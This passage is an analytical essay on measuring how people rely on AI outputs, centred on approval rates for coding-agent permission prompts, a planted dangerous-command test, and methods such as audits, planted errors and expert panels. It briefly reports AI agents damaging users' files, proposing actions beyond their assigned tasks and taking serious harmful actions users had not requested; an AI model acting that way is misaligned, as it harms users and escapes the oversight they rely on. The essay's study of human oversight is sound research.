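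Some users turn on auto-approval despite the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). The paper examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, and auto-approval contributed to 80 of them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, similarly warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference.

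Anthropic's data on its own staff are more informative because they include task success. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, by Claude's own grading, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Less supervision may well have been justified. But if employees step in whenever something goes wrong, they will intervene less as fewer things go wrong, even if their trust stays the same.

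### Approving prompts and rejecting plans

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace manual approval as the default on most of its subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. It acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve prompts without reviewing them.

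An approval rate alone can't show whether a user's trust is calibrated. Suppose 25 of every 1,000 commands deserve rejection. A careful user who approves 968 of the 975 good commands and 2 of the 25 bad ones has a 97 percent approval rate. A careless user who approves 946 good commands and 24 bad ones has the same rate. The wrong-reliance rate, the share of bad commands approved, is 8 percent for the careful user and 96 percent for the careless one.

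If at most 3 percent of commands deserve rejection, a 97 percent approval rate is consistent with any wrong-reliance rate (the share of bad commands that users approve) from 0 to 100 percent. If 10 percent deserve rejection, users must have approved at least 70 percent of the bad ones. The approval rate would therefore be good evidence of carelessness only if bad commands were fairly common.

Anthropic doesn't report how common they are. It does report that among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested. But those sessions were already suspicious, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary prompts.

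The 97 percent also leaves out people who have stopped answering prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and about half of active command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without a prompt.

Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93 percent. Users may have become less careful since then, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. Growing use of permission rules is a less likely cause, because it takes commands that users would have approved out of the count, which by itself should lower the rate.

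Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, far more often than they reject prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely, but plans may instead be unsatisfactory more often, since a safe plan can still differ from what the user wanted.

Suppose a user rejects 90 percent of unsatisfactory proposals and 1 percent of satisfactory ones, whether they are plans or commands. If 43 percent of plans and about 2 percent of commands were unsatisfactory, this user would reject 39 percent of plans and 3 percent of commands. The two published rates could therefore come from users who review plans and commands equally carefully.

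Plans may also be easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on one line. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. If users do examine commands less closely than plans, this may be partly because the prompts show so little information.

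### The planted-command test

Anthropic also commissioned a test that, unlike the approval rate, includes a set of commands that users clearly should have rejected. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

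Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it, so the wrong-reliance rate was 86.4 percent, with a margin of error of about 2 points. This rate is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 97 percent figure, because a high share of safe commands cannot explain it.

But Anthropic doesn't report how often the same testers approved safe commands, so we can't calculate d-prime, which measures how well they told safe commands from unsafe ones. If they approved 86.4 percent of safe commands, d-prime would be 0, meaning they couldn't tell them apart at all. At 97 percent it would be 0.78, and at 99.5 percent it would be 1.48.

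The missing rate also makes it hard to interpret the change over a session. Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic presents this as people doing worse over time. Testers did let more dangerous commands through, but if their approval of safe commands rose from 95 to 99 percent, d-prime would have stayed at about 0.7, meaning they could still tell dangerous commands from safe ones equally well but had become more willing to approve both.

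Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline is also a comparison between different people. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts before the planted one, that could explain some of the decline. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in the later group, so readers can't tell how precise the 5 percent figure is.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, either. They had little to lose if a command destroyed files in a test environment, so they may have approved commands they would have rejected at work. But knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the test to argue for replacing manual approval with its own automated check. An independent repeat that reported both rates would be valuable.

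### Independent studies of approval

Two small independent studies do report both rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked Americans outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. One group of 34 participants had to approve or deny every action.

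Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers six safe and six unsafe requests each. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless in isolation, such as sending an approved auditor a file containing invoice details that the user had said not to share. Different groups saw an ordinary prompt, the exact command, a full log of the agent's actions with the user's original instructions, or the same log and instructions with a summary of the consequences.

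The table covers Yan's group and three of these four. The last column shows the approval rate each group would have if only 2 percent of actions were unacceptable and people approved acceptable and unacceptable actions at the same rates as in the study.

| Group | Acceptable actions approved | Unacceptable actions approved | Approval rate in the study | Approval rate with 2% unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
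| Yan, approving every action | 94.1% | 40.3% | 73% | 93% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 91.7% | 55.0% | 73% | 91% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 87.5% | 32.5% | 60% | 86% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence summary | 85.8% | 24.2% | 55% | 85% |

The first two groups have the same approval rate, but the second approved many more of the actions it should have rejected. All four rates in the last column are high, even though the wrong-reliance rates range from 24 to 55 percent.

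Approving an unacceptable action wasn't always a sign of too much trust. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people with the ordinary prompt couldn't see the user's restrictions or the agent's earlier steps, so they often had no way to know that a request was unsafe. Showing the full log cut unsafe approvals from 55.0 to 32.5 percent but raised the median decision time from 16 to 39 seconds. The further improvement with the summary could be due to chance.

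In Yan's study, an action counted as unacceptable if it went beyond the task, whether or not the participant welcomed it. In the group asked to approve each action, 88 percent allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might appreciate. Only 21 percent let it post publicly that they were travelling.

Yan's results also suggest that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough to make people more careful. Another group wrote rules in advance for which kinds of action the agent could take without asking, had to ask about or could never take. They mostly chose to be asked, and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. Yet 60 percent of the unacceptable actions went ahead, compared with 40 percent in the group that approved everything by hand.

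*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that many developers approve actions without looking closely. Of the 203 developers surveyed about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading sensitive files, 64 percent said they often approved at least one type without close review. The sample wasn't representative and the answers were self-reported, but the result supports Anthropic's suspicion about reflexive approval better than the 97 percent figure does.

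This doesn't show that these developers trusted their agents. Sixty-two percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands. Those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70 versus 43 percent), even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long they had used agents.

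Developers may also check an agent's work later. About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, and 61 percent of that group still often approved some type of action without close review. A record of approvals would not show how carefully they reviewed the code. But reviewing code later can't undo some actions, such as sending a password to an outside server.

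### Tracking acceptance alongside outcomes

In *Measuring What Matters*, Nkoom (2026) proposes a partial remedy for websites that use AI to recommend homes to buyers. The sites would track the acceptance rate, which is the share of recommendations that people save, share or visit without changing them, alongside buyers' post-visit ratings of how well the homes matched their needs. High acceptance with poor matches would be a sign of over-reliance.

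This is better than tracking acceptance alone, but poor matches can have other causes. A buyer may visit a home because they don't trust the recommendation and want to check it. Ratings after visits also cover only the homes people visited, so they can't show how many good recommendations people rejected.

Outcome ratings would distinguish the careful reviewers from the random ones in the earlier example, but they also rise when the AI improves, even if people get no better at choosing which recommendations to accept. A company would also need to check a sample of the rejected recommendations to tell whether people are choosing well.

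Nkoom doesn't follow the advice consistently. A shorter list of essential measures for teams with few resources includes the acceptance rate as a way to detect over-reliance before launch but leaves out the post-visit ratings.

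## When are raw rates still informative, and what must be reported with them?

A raw rate directly answers the question of how much people use an AI tool, and sometimes that is the only question. Hospitals, for example, have tried language models that draft replies to patients' messages. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. A hospital deciding whether to keep the tool needs those figures, whatever its clinicians think of the AI.

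Raw rates also measure workload. In the tie-breaking procedure that Berger and colleagues tested, a second person had to settle disagreements in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. A clinic planning its staffing should use that rate without correcting for chance, because a disagreement that arose by chance takes just as long to settle.

Companies can collect these rates continuously at little cost. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), which tracks how people use Claude, samples enough conversations to show patterns by the hour. Nobody could grade outputs at that pace, and some outputs, such as a draft wedding speech, have no correct answer to grade against. Raw rates can still help detect changes. If users keep 60 percent of an AI's drafts one week and 40 percent the next, something has probably changed, although the rate doesn't show whether the drafts,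 the requests or the users did.

Raw rates can support some conclusions about reliance too, but only with a suitable design or some extra information.

### Experiments with the same items and AI answers

Suppose researchers assign people at random to two displays, and both groups review the same AI outputs. The share of outputs on which relying is right, *q*, is then the same for both groups, so

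difference in reliance level = *q* × difference in *H* + (1 − *q*) × difference in *F*.

If the approval rates differ by more than chance would explain, the group with the higher rate relies on the AI more, but it may not be any better at choosing which drafts to approve. Suppose 80 of 100 drafts are good and a new display raises the approval rate by 6 points. If the extra approvals all go to good drafts, *H* rises by 7.5 points. If they all go to faulty ones, *F* rises by 30 points and six more faulty replies reach customers.

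Agreement rates are also informative in the same kind of experiment, because both groups have the same baseline agreement. But a high baseline shrinks the difference between the groups' rates, as shown earlier, so a small study could easily miss it.

### Holding the item mix fixed

Analysts can compare rates over time by adjusting them to a fixed mix of items. They sort the items into kinds, calculate the rate for each kind in each period, and average those rates using the same weights in both periods.

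In the earlier reversal example, the team delegated more of both the hard and the easy items, but its overall rate fell from 60 to 45 percent. With equal weights for hard and easy items, the rate rises instead:

- Before: 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20 = 45 percent
- After: 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55 percent

The overall rate here would rise by 10 points under any weights, because both rates rose by 10 points. The weights matter when the rates move in opposite directions. If delegation had risen by 10 points on hard items and fallen by 10 on easy ones, the overall rate would have risen by 6 points with hard items weighted at 80 percent and fallen by 4 with them weighted at 30 percent. Analysts should therefore choose the weights before seeing the results and also publish the separate rates.

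Anthropic's *Economic Index* makes an adjustment of this kind when it compares countries. Coding makes up over half of Claude use in India but only about a third worldwide, so differences in raw rates would partly reflect differences in the type of work. After Anthropic controlled for the mix of tasks, people in low-adoption countries were more likely to delegate complete tasks than people in high-adoption countries. Using adoption to measure trust would therefore rank the countries in roughly the opposite order from using delegation.

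Re-weighting corrects only for differences that someone recorded. If one country's coding tasks are harder than another's, re-weighting by a single "coding" category won't correct for that. The method also needs some items of each kind in both periods, and labels that don't depend on what people did. If a team labels an item hard because they gave it to the AI, the adjustment is circular. Re-weighting also doesn't remove the effect of an AI upgrade between the two periods.

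### What an approval rate can rule out

People can't catch more bad outputs than they reject in total. This limits the catch rate, the share of bad outputs that they reject (1 − *F*):

catch rate ≤ (1 − approval rate) / share of outputs that are bad.

At the 97 percent approval rate discussed earlier, people catch at most 30 percent of the bad outputs if 10 percent of all outputs are bad, and at most 60 percent if 5 percent are.

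The limit assumes that people never reject a good output, so the true catch rate is usually lower. For the participants in Yan's study who decided on every action, the formula gives a limit of 69 percent, and they caught 60 percent. If we also know how often people reject good outputs, we can calculate the catch rate itself. In the example with 10 percent bad outputs and a 30 percent limit, if people reject 1 percent of the good outputs, the catch rate is exactly 21 percent.

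A high approval rate can show that reviewers are approving bad outputs, but only if someone has graded enough outputs to estimate how many are bad.

### Random audits

The most direct method is to have someone grade a random sample of the AI's outputs, including those users rejected, without seeing what the users decided. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies keep similar records for research done by AI. The companies would record whether a person reviewed each output, what defects it had and how severe they were, and would report how long the defects took to find.

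The main cost is grading, and it rises as the AI improves, because *F* depends only on the AI's errors. A sample of 200 outputs from a 95 percent accurate AI contains about 10 errors. If people accepted 5 of them, the estimate of *F* is 50 percent, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10) = 0.16, or 16 percentage points.

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 81 percent, so this audit could hardly distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. The same sample gives a precise estimate of *H* because it contains about 190 correct outputs. If *H* is 90 percent, its standard error is about 2 points.

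| AI accuracy | Errors in 200 outputs | Standard error of *F* when *F* is 50% | Outputs to grade for a standard error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 8 points | 500 |
| 95% | 10 | 16 points | 2,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 35 points | 10,000 |

Comparing two groups requires even more data. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in *F* from 50 to 30 percent, researchers need about 93 errors in each group, which means nearly 1,900 outputs per group if the AI is 95 percent accurate. These figures assume that every judgement is independent, which is too optimistic if the same few people make many of them.

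Lee (2026) suggests in *From Accuracy to Readiness* that when correct answers are slow or expensive to get, companies could grade a sample or use substitutes, such as how often people disagree with the AI or escalate a case. Grading a sample is safer because *F* can't be calculated from disagreements alone, which leave out the errors people accepted.

Grading every rejected output and a random sample of the approved ones can reduce the number of outputs that need grading. Suppose people reject 300 of 10,000 outputs, of which 250 are errors, and approve the other 9,700, of which 250 are also errors. Grading all 300 rejected outputs and a random 1,000 of the approved ones estimates *F* about as precisely as grading 2,000 outputs drawn at random from all 10,000.

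An early audit will also miss defects that take months to become apparent, and will count those outputs as good. Users probably missed these defects too, so *F* will look lower than it is.

### Planted errors

When errors are scarce, researchers can add their own. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI tool that looks for mistakes in research papers. Human annotators checked the 316 possible mistakes it flagged, which showed how many were real but not how many mistakes the tool had missed. To estimate that, the researchers inserted 90 mistakes into copies of papers and counted how many the tool found.

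The same approach works for human reviewers, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a version of it for the oversight of AI agents. With 100 planted errors, the standard error of *F* is at most 5 percentage points. But someone has to write plausible errors, reviewers spend time on them, and the company has to make sure they do no damage. Researchers must also record how people treat good outputs. Anthropic's report on its planted-command test did not include this information.

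Airports have long tested security officers with planted threats. Software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' bags, and airports record how many the officers find. At many European airports, officers who find too few must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers to rate the realism of 600 X-ray images with planted threats. The images came from an airport where officers found 88 percent of such threats. About 34 percent of the images looked unrealistic. Some showed a weapon passing through another object, and others showed one where no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. If officers found every threat in the unrealistic images, they found only 82 percent of those in the realistic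 ones. Nobody knows whether they did, but unrealistic planted errors could make reviewers look better than they are.

The catch rate also depends on what kinds of errors researchers plant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI systems on them. Seven errors escaped every system, and all seven were deletions of information rather than inserted mistakes. Human reviewers may have different weaknesses, but a test without omissions can't measure how well they notice missing information.

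The size of the errors also matters. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) showed 12 experts an AI's ratings of teaching videos on a five-point scale, after secretly changing some by at least two points. Experts caught 29 percent of the two-point changes and 55 percent of the four-point changes. Overall, they objected to 44 percent of the planted ratings and 10 percent of the AI's accurate ones. If not objecting counts as relying on the AI, *H* is 0.90 and *F* is 0.56. Dong and colleagues had planted 34 ratings but had to discard 8 because the error wasn't clear enough, which shows how hard it is to plant clear errors in a subjective task.

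Planting errors can also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure, because it makes errors more common. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) had 290 people on a medical labelling platform look for cancerous white blood cells. A third of the images had known answers, and people got feedback on those. Cancerous cells always made up 20 percent of the other images. When the researchers increased the share of cancerous cells among the known-answer images from 20 to 50 percent, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

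This is what we would expect if people had changed their criterion rather than become better at recognising cancer. A company that plants many errors and tells reviewers which ones they missed may also make them stricter, and so measure a catch rate that won't last after the test. Airports want stricter officers because people tend to overlook rare threats. A company that only wants to measure ordinary behaviour should plant errors rarely and withhold feedback until the test ends.

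### A group without advice

A group that works on the same items without the AI shows how accurate people are unaided and how often they would agree with the AI anyway. The earlier correction formula uses that baseline to estimate the switch rate. Collecting the baseline can take a lot of work. For the two colonoscopy datasets that Berger and colleagues used, 21 endoscopists made 10,584 diagnoses without the AI's advice.

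Researchers need a comparison group that works without the AI even when everyone answers once before seeing its advice. The experts in Dong and colleagues' study rated the videos alone, then saw the AI's ratings and could revise their own. Where the researchers hadn't planted an error, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that practice could explain part of the improvement, because no group rated the videos twice without the AI.

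In a workplace that has used an AI for years, people may be out of practice at working without it. Testing them without the AI would still show how accurate they are on their own today, but could understate how accurate they were before the workplace adopted it.

### Expert panels

Some tasks, such as rating a teaching video, have no answer key, so researchers need experts to provide a reference judgement, which is expensive. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), a study of AI-assisted social science, three PhD-level reviewers each assessed all 280 outputs. They used a standard rubric but still often disagreed, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.67.

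Dong and colleagues' experts agreed with one another much less. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa, was 0.38 before they saw the AI's ratings and 0.50 afterwards. Dong and colleagues take the rise as evidence that the AI helps experts judge more consistently, but people who see the same ratings tend to move closer together whether or not those ratings are right.

A panel that has seen the AI's output can also make the AI look too accurate. Dong and colleagues' main reference came from a researcher who had read the AI's comments as well as the experts' ratings. The AI's average error was 0.55 points compared with that reference, but 0.85 compared with the ratings the experts gave before they saw the AI. Some of the gap may be legitimate, because the AI noticed a biology mistake that all 12 experts had missed. The safest approach is to have the panel judge before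 seeing the AI's output, and then calculate *H* and *F* separately for items on which the panel largely agrees.

### What to report

Raees and Papangelis found that experiments on appropriate reliance use many different measures, and they call for more consensus to make results easier to compare. Lee's "reliance slope", for example, is *H* − *F* calculated from final answers on all items, not only those where the person and the AI initially disagreed. On two-option questions, someone who is right 75 percent of the time and never sees the AI would score 50 points on this measure, but zero if only initial disagreements counted. Researchers therefore need to state which items their *H* and *F* cover.

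Readers also need to know how harmful each kind of error is. The lenient reviewer in the earlier example sent 12 faulty replies and held back 8 good ones, while the strict one sent 2 and held back 48. If each error counts as 1 unit of harm, the lenient reviewer does better, with a total of 20 compared with 50. If sending a faulty reply counts as 10 units and holding back a good one still counts as 1, the strict reviewer does better, with 68 compared with 128.

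A study or product report that uses a raw rate to support a claim about trust should therefore include:

- the AI's accuracy and people's unaided accuracy, both on the same items
- the item mix, with a separate rate for each kind of item
- *H* and *F* with confidence intervals, and the number of AI errors behind *F*
- the reliance level, and whether it is an agreement, switch, delegation or approval rate
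- the cost of accepting a wrong output and of rejecting a right one
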